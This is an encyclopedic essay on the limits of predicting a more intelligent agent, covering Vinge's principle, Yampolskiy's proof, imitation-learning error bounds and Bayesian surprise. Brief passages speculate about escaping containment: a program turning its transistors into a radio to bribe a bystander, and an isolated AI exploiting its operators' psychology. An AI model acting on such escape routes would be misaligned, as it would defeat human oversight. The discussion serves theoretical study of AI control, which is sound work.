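# Limits on predicting or understanding a more intelligent mind

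## What would it mean to predict or understand a more intelligent mind?

Whether a mind can predict or understand a more intelligent one is an old theme in science fiction and is still debated in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI). The question applies to chess programs that beat their own programmers and to hypothetical machines that would outdo people at everything. The usual answer is no. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) put this more carefully in *Unpredictability of AI*, writing that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals.

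The claim depends heavily on its qualifiers. Without "precisely", it would be false on Yampolskiy's own account, since he allows that statistical forecasts of such a system may beat chance. Whether anyone can predict the system therefore depends on what is being predicted and under what conditions. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The predictor is the person, program or mind that tries to work out in advance what the agent will do.

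### Moves, outcomes and goals

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who supplied much of this subject's vocabulary, describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives them to the airport. At each junction, the visitor can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but is confident throughout that it will reach the airport. Each turn is a move, a specific action at one decision point. Arrival at the airport is the outcome, the state of affairs that the moves bring about. The goal is what the friend is aiming for, which is that the visitor catches the flight.

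Knowing the friend's goal is not enough to predict the outcome. As Yudkowsky points out, the visitor must also believe that the friend plans competently and knows the roads. A well-meaning friend who is new in town may get lost. Some outcomes are also predictable without any goal behind them. One reader of the essay objected that a ball in a pinball machine will end up in the hole at the bottom whatever it hits on the way, even though gravity is not intelligent.

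Chess is a convenient example partly because its rules supply the goal. Outside games, a predictor may have to work out the goal and may never get it exactly right. Yampolskiy writes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", which rules out few actions.

An outcome doesn't have to be a complete final state either. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends forecasting what it calls validity indicators, such as how well a system will perform or whether it will be safe, rather than its full behaviour. This advice makes most sense for generative models, which produce new text or images. Users want to know beforehand whether the model's answer will be good, but if they could write out the answer themselves in advance, they wouldn't need the model.

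### Explaining a decision, understanding a mind

Explaining a decision means giving someone the reasons for it, usually after the agent has made it, in terms they can follow and check. Understanding a mind means knowing how it works well enough to say how it gets from what it perceives to what it does. Both differ from prediction, and people often have one of the three without the others.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew how it chose its moves but could not predict what it would play next. By contrast, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought that the teacher of a machine that learns would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

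In an email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that humans might foresee some simple things about superhuman minds while grasping almost nothing of their thoughts. He took up the analogy that such minds will be to people as people are to insects. Insects probably understand nothing, he granted, but their instincts embody a model of the world that includes humans, and the model works in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including some humans who are trying to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company. This is a fair point about coarse prediction, but it is less comforting than it looks, because natural selection fitted lice to human habits over a very long run of encounters by eliminating the lice that did not fit.

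A person can fail to understand a design even when nothing about it is hidden. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a 21st-century air conditioner. The blueprint shows the whole design, but the reader might still not recognise it as a way to cool a room. However, this reader has the same kind of brain as the engineer who drew it, and lacks some physics that a patient teacher could supply. Whether teaching could also close a gap in intelligence is a separate question.

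### What can vary in a prediction

A prediction may be exact or probabilistic. Turing discussed the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers a digital computer could not predict exactly. If asked for the value of π, the digital computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Turing was interested in imitation, but his list of probabilities has the same form as a probabilistic forecast. Such forecasts can also be uninformative. Someone who gives each of twenty legal chess moves a probability of 5 percent will always be right about the frequencies, but the forecast does not show which moves are more likely.

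Predicting one decision is much easier than predicting all of them. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. This doesn't refute Yampolskiy's claim, because he wrote that we cannot "consistently" predict a more intelligent mind. The claim is modest, since it could be true even of someone who predicts most moves correctly.

Prediction also depends on what the predictor can observe. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. The program was not more intelligent than its observers, and anyone with its instructions and enough patience could have worked out every reply in advance. Behaviour alone can be a poor guide to an agent of any level of ability.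 *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a similar result, without assuming that the AI system is more intelligent than the observer. If the system becomes aware that some part of its surroundings has changed, but the change is under-specified, an observer who has seen only the system's earlier behaviour cannot guarantee a prediction in any context, because in the worst case the system might interpret the change in an arbitrary way.

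To be useful in practice, a prediction must also be ready before the agent acts. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about superhuman chess programs to what their programmers can predict "without machine aid". A reader replied that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its computations on paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Whether this counts as prediction depends partly on how the word is defined. Working on paper would be too slow to be useful, but a copy of the program on a faster computer would produce the answer in time if it received the same inputs as the original.

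### More intelligent at what?

Deep Blue played better chess than any human and could do nothing else, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was more intelligent than Kasparov without naming a domain. An AI can also be unpredictable without being generally superior. Yampolskiy cites the possibility of an AI that is less competent than a human overall but whose strategies would surprise humans because it searches among options they handle badly.

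How well a more intelligent mind can be predicted also depends on the domain. In noughts and crosses, an adult can consider every possibility and knows the best reply to each, so a superhuman player could do nothing surprising. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, contrasted such games, which have a complete theory, with chess, checkers, war and business competition, which have none. A domain is rich for a predictor if it is too complicated for that predictor to know the best move. Checkers, for example, is as rich as ever for a person at a board, even though researchers at the University of Alberta worked out by computer in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw.

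The entry *Rich domain* adds a second condition, that the known workings of the domain give no easy way to rule an event out. Chess as a purely logical game meets only the first condition. No human can search all of it, but the rules guarantee that a bishop will never leave squares of its own colour. Yudkowsky observes in *Logical game* that a player in a real-world game can also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while he looks away, so he counts the real-world game as rich and the purely logical one as not. For predicting moves, only the size of the search matters, and by that standard both forms of chess are rich. The second condition matters more for predicting outcomes, because it determines whether a predictor can safely say that something will not happen.

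The mathematical results on this subject instead treat a mind as a program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output R(D). R must be able to simulate any other program, but it doesn't have to be good at anything. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory could meet this requirement, so a theorem about such machines is a theorem about general-purpose programs, and applying it to a difference in intelligence requires a further argument.

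### Where the worry came from

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. A later variant of her remark was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and he blamed his own failure to do enough calculation, or his doing it in a hurried, slipshod fashion. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. On this account, machines surprise people who haven't fully worked out what to expect, and more work would remove the surprise.

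Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, was less relaxed. He was thinking of checkers programs that learned from experience and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that even if people can in principle eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they make, they may not be able to do so in much less time than the machine takes to act, or even within a given number of generations. Their understanding could then come too late, like that of a driver who learns of the danger after the car has hit the wall. Wiener's obstacle is still a shortage of time, but one that people may be unable to overcome.

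Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into the problem when writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with an artificially amplified mind, and he wanted to follow it with one about the first amplified human. When he tried something like that, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later described this as a problem for any writer who considers an intelligence greater than his own.

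Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extended this from characters to history. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully now felt "an opaque wall across the future". He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast weakly superhuman, and said strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. If not, Turing's remedy of more calculation may not help a predictor with the wrong kind of mind.

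Vinge's claim was somewhat weaker than the image of a wall suggests. When the economist Robin Hanson pressed him for a definite claim in the 1998 debate, Vinge said only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and added that he enjoyed speculating about it. The narrower idea about predicting moves has lasted better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says it already applies to current AI systems, argues that uncertainty about a system's actions grows with its capabilities, and uses this to explain why concrete stories of AI catastrophe are so hard to write.

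### Four claims

Out of this history come four claims that often travel together, though each could be true while the others are false.

1. A weaker predictor cannot foresee the exact moves of a stronger agent in a rich domain, even if it knows the agent's goal. This is Vinge's principle, and it leaves open whether the predictor can foresee the outcome.
2. Computability theory forbids prediction. The argument starts from Turing's proof that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. It concerns programs as such, clever or stupid.
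3. Possible minds are infinitely many and so unlike one another that they are mutually unknowable. If so, the barrier would stand between equals as well.
4. Nobody can explain a smarter mind's decisions to a weaker one. This could hold even for a predictor who never missed a move, because someone who runs a copy of a program sees what it will do without necessarily learning why.

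## Why should a smarter agent's moves be unpredictable to a weaker one?

The usual argument for Vinge's principle is that anyone who could predict a stronger player could also copy it. In Arbital's example, someone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making those moves. No human plays that well, so no human has that knowledge. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to work out its moves in their heads when they wrote a program that plays better than they do.

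In *Belief in intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he plays chess too poorly to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. To guess either player's next move, he can only choose the best move he can find, so he makes the same guess for both. Anyone who played his guesses would play exactly as well as he does. A weak player could guess slightly better by memorising Kasparov's favourite openings, but someone playing those guesses would also play better, until the memorised moves ran out.

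### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a proof by contradiction in 2019, and he repeated it word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
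4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. So nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

To show that nobody can predict a superintelligence precisely and consistently, Yampolskiy first supposes that someone can predict every one of its decisions correctly. This supposition is stronger than it looks. If such a person is impossible, it follows only that everyone gets at least one decision wrong, and someone could still get just one wrong in a million.

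In chess, it is reasonable to infer that someone who can predict a player's moves can also make them, because moving the pieces takes no skill. The inference is less reasonable in tennis, since a spectator who knew where a champion would aim every shot still couldn't play the shots. To match a superintelligence by predicting it, the predictor also has to know each decision in time to act on it. They also have to know what the superintelligence would do in their own position, which the superintelligence may never have got into.

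The weakest step in the proof is the inference that a person who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart as it is. A person who hears Deep Blue's moves through an earpiece makes the same decisions as Deep Blue but is no better at chess than before. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the person and the earpiece together play as well as Deep Blue, but his definition of superintelligence compares the system with people, who don't normally have a superintelligence helping them. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the person's time, tools and information stay the same throughout.

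"As smart as" also has to mean "as good at this task". An adult who knows noughts and crosses plays it as well as any superintelligence could, so the adult can predict a superintelligence's moves in that game without contradiction. Arbital avoids this problem by limiting Vinge's principle to rich domains. Yampolskiy says unpredictability is strongest in novel domains, but he doesn't limit his proof to them. He could instead suppose that a person predicts the superintelligence in every domain, but then he would have shown only that the person fails to predict it in at least one.

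### Cases where a weaker predictor succeeds

The Arbital reader who proposed running Deep Blue's program on paper was right to conclude that Vinge's principle does not hold for Deep Blue "unless there are time constraints". With unlimited time and paper, anyone who can follow instructions could both play as well as Deep Blue and predict its moves, so Deep Blue would not be the stronger player and the principle would not apply. A fair comparison gives the predictor the same time and tools for predicting as for playing. With three minutes a move and no computer, a person can neither play like Deep Blue nor predict its moves.

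Vinge's principle is about predicting all of an agent's moves, so being able to predict forced or obvious ones, such as recapturing a queen, doesn't refute it. But because such moves exist, we can't use the principle to tell whether a particular move is predictable.

Exact prediction can fail even in noughts and crosses, where the best play is well known. Every opening move leads to a draw if both players then play perfectly, so a perfect player may open anywhere, and another perfect player can't predict where. A player can therefore match another's skill without being able to predict their moves, even though predicting every move would be enough to match it.

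A better agent can also be easier to predict than a worse one. Anyone who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can predict a calculator's answer, but a child who is still learning the tables might say 54 or 63. Few people could predict the calculator's answer when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers. The calculator works the same way in both cases, but the predictor no longer knows the right answer. An agent that is improving at a task may therefore become easier to predict until it reaches the predictor's level, and harder after that.

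Unpredictability is not evidence of intelligence. Nobody can predict how a fair die will land, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests that in most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, the program may only have been searching a space that people search badly.

### How many wrong predictions does a gap in skill require?

We can make the copying argument exact without defining intelligence. Suppose a deterministic agent, one that always does the same thing in the same position, makes T decisions and then receives a payoff between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A predictor names one move in each position, and e is the chance that the predictor is wrong, averaged over the T positions the agent actually reaches. Now suppose a copy takes the agent's place and makes the predicted move every time, against the same opponent and with the same luck.

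The copy and the agent stay in step until the first wrong prediction. So the copy can only go astray if the predictor is wrong about at least one of the agent's own T positions. The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the chances of an error at each position, which is Te. The copy therefore reproduces the agent's whole run with probability at least 1 − Te. When it does, it gets the same payoff as the agent. When it doesn't, it falls short by at most 1. If D is the amount by which the agent outperforms the copy on average, then

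D ≤ Te, and so e ≥ D/T.

Suppose a weaker predictor, with a given amount of time and given tools, cannot come within D of the agent's performance by any method. Copying its own predictions of the agent's decisions is one such method, so under the same limits the predictor must be wrong about at least D/T of those decisions. This theorem is the version of Vinge's principle that survives the objections.

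This bound is also much weaker than people tend to expect. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, and the agent wins every game while the copy loses every game. Then T is 40 and D is 1, so the predictor must be wrong at least 2.5 percent of the time. A predictor could predict 97.5 percent of the agent's moves correctly and still produce a copy that loses every game, if it made exactly one mistake per game and that mistake was always fatal. If the errors were independent instead, the copy would get through all 40 moves without one in about 36 percent of games, and would win those.

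A smaller gap requires even fewer errors. If the agent scores 75 percent and the copy scores 25 percent against the same opponents, the minimum error rate over 40 moves is 1.25 percent. The bound is strictest for a single decision, where the error rate must be at least the whole gap.

The agent has to be deterministic because random choices prevent exact prediction without making the copy any worse. A good player of rock, paper, scissors picks at random, so even an equally good player guesses their move wrong two times in three. But a copy that also picks at random plays just as well. The same argument works for agents that choose at random if e measures the difference between the predicted probabilities and the agent's real ones.

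### The same bound in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to do a task by predicting what an expert would do, arrived at this bound for practical reasons. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a copying program's errors compound, so that the guarantee on its performance worsens with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

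J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²e,

where J is the expected total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1. The square comes from their way of keeping score. The chance of going astray is at most Te, as before, but a copy that goes astray can now lose up to T, one unit for each step. Dividing everything by T, so that the total lies between 0 and 1, gives Te again.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the extra loss at about min{H, eH²}, where H is the number of steps, because no program can lose more than H in total. With 40 steps and an error rate of 2.5 percent, both terms equal 40. The bound then no longer guarantees anything, which agrees with the chess example.

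Ross and colleagues also report an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. With the same figures, 40 items and an error rate of 2.5 percent, the program makes one mistake on average if it sees the correct previous item each time. By his formula, it makes about twelve if it has to build on its own earlier outputs.

This is why a good predictor can be a bad player. Someone who guesses each of a grandmaster's moves while watching a game sees the real move after each guess, so the next guess starts from a sound position. If they played their guesses instead, their mistakes would carry over into later positions. They would soon face positions that the grandmaster would never have reached and that they have never seen a grandmaster handle.

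How much this matters depends on whether a player can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which e is the error rate in the positions that the copy itself reaches. If one wrong move never loses more than u when the agent takes over immediately afterwards, the copy's total extra loss over T moves is at most uTe. For example, if no single mistake loses more than a tenth of a game's points, and the copy still scores 50 fewer points than the agent per 100 games of 40 moves each, the predictor must be wrong in at least 12.5 percent of the copy's positions. Vinge's principle therefore has more force where individual mistakes do little damage, because a large gap in results then requires many wrong predictions. Where one mistake can decide the game, the copy can do very badly even if the predictor is almost always right.

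### Options the predictor never thought of

A predictor can miss a move by considering it and rejecting it, or by never thinking of it. Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't keep all of its possible strategies in mind, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, where it may do things the novice can't imagine, but it is containable outside the game, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

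Arbital derives uncontainability from Vinge's principle, arguing that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies it. But when a stronger agent wins by choosing better, the weaker player must have either missed the winning strategy or misjudged it, and only missing it counts as uncontainability. A chess beginner, for example, can list every legal move and still pick a bad one. The inference is safer for open-ended problems, such as designing a machine or running a campaign, where nobody can list all the options.

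The argument also requires that more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Arbital excludes problems in which one answer works and all others are equally bad, such as opening a safe with a long random combination. Wrong guesses give no clue to the right one, so a very intelligent agent limited to the dial might do little better than a person trying combinations one by one.

The anonymous entry *real is rich* claims that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or may be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with many others. Even noughts and crosses might be a rich domain. In an example from Arbital, a program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a domain closed. But such connections matter only if the agent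 can use them. The program would need information about radios, the internet and bystanders, and a program that only looks up moves in a table has none.

Cognitive uncontainability has a strong form, in which people wouldn't recognise the agent's strategy as a good one even if someone described it to them exactly, just as the medieval reader wouldn't recognise the air conditioner's blueprint as a good way to cool a house. The entry *strong uncontainability* adds that this reader could still suggest sensible ways to do it, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. The reader can't understand the air conditioner because it depends on background facts they don't know, such as how pressure relates to temperature.

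There are two main arguments for expecting a much more intelligent agent to make moves that people can't predict. One is that people understand some domains badly. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the ways of exploiting it that people have already discovered were often surprising, so there are probably more. The other is that people in the 10th century couldn't have predicted the limits of what people in the 20th would do, and it would be a coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the real laws of the universe.

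The historical argument is good evidence that unfamiliar strategies exist, but poor evidence about intelligence, because people in the 10th century lacked a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, not intelligence. An ordinary engineer with a modern textbook would have been strongly uncontainable to the cleverest person alive in 950. The argument applies to a smarter agent only if the agent would discover new facts much faster than people do, or already has facts that they don't. This is plausible for an agent that can run experiments, but less so for one that has only the information people have given it.

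Some domains, though, seem well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely and how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe, provides weaker evidence against the most extreme surprises. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to new places, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. But this doesn't rule out surprising things that an agent could do on Earth.

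These arguments are about different domains, so they can all be right. Strong uncontainability can't hold everywhere, since no agent has an incomprehensible way of winning at noughts and crosses as a pure game. The difficult cases are mixed, such as an AI system on an isolated computer whose operators read its output, because the physics of the computer may be well understood but the psychology of the operators isn't. The entry leaves open whether anyone could reasonably be closer to 20 percent or 80 percent confident that such isolation works, even under the best conditions and with no rich output channel.

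### Does prediction get steadily harder as intelligence rises?

Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between it and the agent. By surprise he means how much an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. He doesn't derive the rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the example of a calculator, which becomes unpredictable when the numbers get longer.

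*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that more intelligent agents are harder to predict because they generally have better models of their environment. The essay defines intelligence as the ability to act adaptively in many contexts towards plausible goals, and acting adaptively in a complex environment requires a good model of it. To predict what an agent will do, one must account for its current state, its model, the value it places on different results and the policy that follows from these. In the extreme case, a less intelligent predictor would have to use a worse model of the world to predict a better one accurately, which the essay treats as a contradiction.

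The argument does not always hold, because a predictor with a worse model of the world overall may still have a good model of this agent, or of the few parts of the world that matter to its next decision. A patient knows far less medicine than a doctor, but may know from experience that this doctor always prescribes the same drug for a sore throat. The argument also assumes that a better model is harder to predict. But models also converge on the truth as they improve, and according to the essay itself, the agent's estimates of value approach the true values on easy problems. A predictor who knows the truth about such a problem can predict the better agent more easily than the worse one.

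The essay considers the reply that a weaker predictor might have a faster or simpler way of computing what the agent will do. It answers that more intelligent agents have probably been under more pressure to be fast and simple themselves, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. It therefore calls the weaker predictor's success "implausible in practice", which is a reasonable judgement but weaker than calling it impossible. The essay also notes that people are often surprised by what new AI systems can do. But failing to foresee a future system's capabilities is different from mispredicting an existing system's decisions, and may have more to do with how little anyone understands about training.

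Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also propose a trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before going through it. They then argue that a useful method of prediction must be simpler than the system it predicts, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could apply any such method to itself. It would then know its conclusion in advance, contrary to the assumption, so no such method exists. They admit that they have no argument from first principles for the assumption. They also allow that an outsider who knew someone's brain states in enough detail might predict whether that person would choose pasta or ratatouille, though they think this would take much more computation than the choice itself. The argument therefore rules out only methods simpler than the system they predict. It rules them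 out for every predictor, however intelligent, so it gives no special reason why a weaker mind should do worse than a stronger one.

The error bound only partly supports the idea that prediction gets steadily harder as the agent gets stronger. The minimum error rate, D/T, rises as the agent pulls ahead of the predictor, but D cannot exceed 1. Once the agent wins every game and the copy loses every game, the minimum stays at 1/T, or 2.5 percent in a 40-move game, however much stronger the agent becomes. An agent far beyond that point may well be much harder to predict than one that has just reached it, but the copying argument gives no reason to think so.

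## How can the outcome be predictable when the moves are not?

A weaker player can't foresee every move of a stronger chess program, but can safely predict that the program will win. The stronger the program, the safer the prediction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the name in its title to this state of mind, in which someone becomes less sure what an agent will do and more sure of the outcome. The entry adds that this contradicts the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

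Yudkowsky makes the same guesses about Kasparov's moves as about an ordinary grandmaster's, yet he believes Kasparov is the better player. In *Belief in intelligence*, he explains that this belief means putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. He can't say which of the vastly many such positions will appear on the board, but his belief is still testable, because a loss or a draw would count against it.

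People more often predict by working forward from the present. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, it will show heads after any even number of minutes and tails after any odd number. The forecast that a friend will get a visitor to the airport is stranger, because the visitor doesn't need to know where the drive starts. If the friend lived across the city, every turn might be different, but the forecast would be the same.

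One reader of the essay replied that this isn't strange, because it is true of every control system. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat switches the heating on and off in response to these things, so they hardly change the temperature. A driver who meets a closed road and takes another one is doing much the same. The forecast fails when the thermostat can't compensate, such as on a night too cold for the heating to keep up.

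### The same expected moves, the opposite expected result

Arbital illustrates the puzzle with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a club player is facing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves he writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to these probabilities. If he has so little idea what Deep Blue will play that he gives twenty moves 5 percent each, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. He therefore has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

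An invented example shows how both expectations can be right. Imagine a hundred positions that look alike to the club player, in each of which Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen. The sacrifice wins in ten of them and loses in the other ninety. The club player can't tell which are which, so he assigns the sacrifice a 10 percent probability in every position. Deep Blue's search can distinguish them, so it sacrifices the queen in exactly the ten positions where doing so wins. RandomBlue also makes about ten sacrifices, but it scatters them over all hundred positions, so on average one wins and nine lose. The club player's probabilities are equally accurate for both programs because they match how often each one sacrifices its queen, but they don't show that Deep Blue does so only when it works.

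A logically omniscient reasoner, one who knows all the consequences of its own beliefs, could not hold these two expectations at once. It could work out the probability of any whole game by multiplying the probabilities of the moves:

P(game) = p(m₁) × p(m₂ given m₁) × p(m₃ given m₁ and m₂) × …

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are Deep Blue's moves, and the opponent's replies follow some fixed rule. RandomBlue draws its moves with these same probabilities, so every possible game is equally likely with either program. A program's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the games it wins, so the reasoner would have to give both programs the same chance or contradict itself.

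Strictly speaking, the club player does contradict himself, but he can't discover this by calculation. With twenty options at each turn, forty moves can go in about 10⁵² different ways, even if his own replies never vary. He rightly bases his belief that Deep Blue will win on its record, which is better evidence than his move probabilities. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the program would also see which ten sacrifices win. It would give each of those a probability of 100 percent and the other ninety zero, and a RandomBlue that used these probabilities would play exactly like Deep Blue.

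Chess differs from pinball in what a predictor has to know. Another reader of *Belief in intelligence* pointed out that someone who knows the chance of each bounce can prove from those chances alone that the ball will reach the bottom. The chances of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict the result of his game, because the predictor also has to know that he is trying to win.

### What an unexpected move shows

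When the club player gives a move x a probability of 90 percent, he is estimating the chance that Deep Blue will rate x above every alternative. In Arbital's notation, this means that EU[x] > EU[y] for every other move y, where EU is Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after the move. Suppose Deep Blue instead plays z, a move he thought very unlikely. He learns that EU[z] > EU[x]. The most likely explanation is that z is much stronger than it looks. He may have overrated x, but that alone wouldn't explain why Deep Blue chose z over all the other moves, including several he thought were better. He should therefore raise his opinion of z and expect to lose sooner.

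In the queen sacrifice example, the human player initially thinks the sacrifice has a 10 percent chance of winning. If Deep Blue makes the sacrifice, he should become almost certain that it wins. If RandomBlue makes it, the chance is still 10 percent, because RandomBlue chooses at random and is just as likely to make the sacrifice in positions where it loses. He now expects to win the game quickly, since RandomBlue has probably lost its queen for nothing.

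Human players fall somewhere between the two programs. Suppose a grandmaster makes this sacrifice in 95 percent of the positions where it wins and in 1 percent of those where it loses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sacrifice by the grandmaster wins is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.009), or about 91 percent. For a rash amateur who makes it in 30 percent of the winning positions and 20 percent of the losing ones, the chance is only 14 percent. So someone who doesn't know how good the player is can't tell whether the sacrifice is more likely to win or lose.

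### Bayesian surprise

Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise. The usual formula is

S = Σ P(H given D) × log₂[P(H given D) / P(H)]

where D is the observation, P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before it, P(H given D) is the probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the rival hypotheses. The result is in bits, and it is zero if the observation changes nothing.

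The answer depends on what the hypotheses are about. The table applies the formula to the queen sacrifice, assuming the club player already knows which program he is facing.

| Subject of the hypotheses | Deep Blue sacrifices | RandomBlue sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Which move comes next | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Whether the sacrifice wins | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| What kind of player it is | 0 bits | 0 bits |

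When the hypotheses are about the next move, both programs are equally surprising, so the measure doesn't distinguish a clever move from a random one. When they are about the kind of player, neither program is surprising, because he has stopped learning about the programs, even though he still can't predict their moves. The surprise differs between the programs only when the hypotheses are about whether the sacrifice wins.

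The formula also doesn't measure the direction in which a belief moves. Suppose he gives an unfamiliar opponent an even chance of winning. A strange move that raises this to 90 percent and one that lowers it to 10 percent both score 0.53 bits, though only the first is bad news for him. The formula also applies only when he observes something. If he thinks for ten more minutes and finds that the sacrifice wins, his beliefs change a great deal, but he has observed nothing new. The theory assumes a reasoner who would have known this already, so describing beliefs about unfinished calculations requires a different kind of theory.

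Right after proposing the measure, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that intelligence shows "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Expressing that balance would take at least two numbers, one for surprise about the moves and one for surprise about the result.

### What a forecast of the outcome requires

An observer can predict an outcome from an agent's goal only if the observer knows the goal, the agent is competent in the domain, and nobody equally good is working against it. A spectator watching a chess master play her six-year-old nephew will predict that she wins, and will be wrong if she lets the boy win so that he enjoys himself. If they switch to a video game that he knows well and she has never tried, she may do her best and still lose. If she then plays chess against another master of her own strength, the spectator may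 know her goal and her skill and still have no idea who will win. Kasparov beat Deep Blue by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version by 3½ to 2½ a year later. Knowing that both sides were superb and playing to win would not have helped to predict either result.

An opponent has to match the more intelligent mind only in the domain in question. An adult can match a superintelligence at noughts and crosses, for example. An opponent can also make up for a lack of skill with a better starting position. A chess master who begins without her queen will lose to many players she would normally beat.

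Evidence of competence usually comes from past results, as it does for Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could also rely on its design. They knew how it searched through possible continuations and which positions it would prefer, so even before it had played anyone, they could be confident that it would try to win. They could find out how well it would do only by letting it play.

Even if the predictor has all of this right, the forecast covers only what the goal determines. A visitor who is sure of reaching the airport may not know whether the friend will break the speed limit on the way. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world, the great majority of them unsafe or otherwise undesirable. He gives no argument for that proportion, but the worry doesn't depend on it. A single harmful path is enough if the agent prefers it and its goal gives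 it no reason to care about the harm.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguished easy predictions from hard ones. When a beginner plays Deep Blue, the winner is easy to predict, but the length of the game and the final position are hard. A rough test is to vary the details the predictor doesn't know and see whether the answer changes. A different opening would change the final position but not the winner. However, the test covers only the details the predictor thinks to vary. The spectator who expects the master to beat her nephew could consider every standard opening and still overlook the possibility that she might want to lose.

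### Is the future beyond superhuman intelligence unknowable?

Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future seems to rule out even easy predictions. Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* how he set up a debate in 1998 to examine the idea. Of the 34 people he invited to comment, 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list. Vinge noted that in the past people had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds. This time the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

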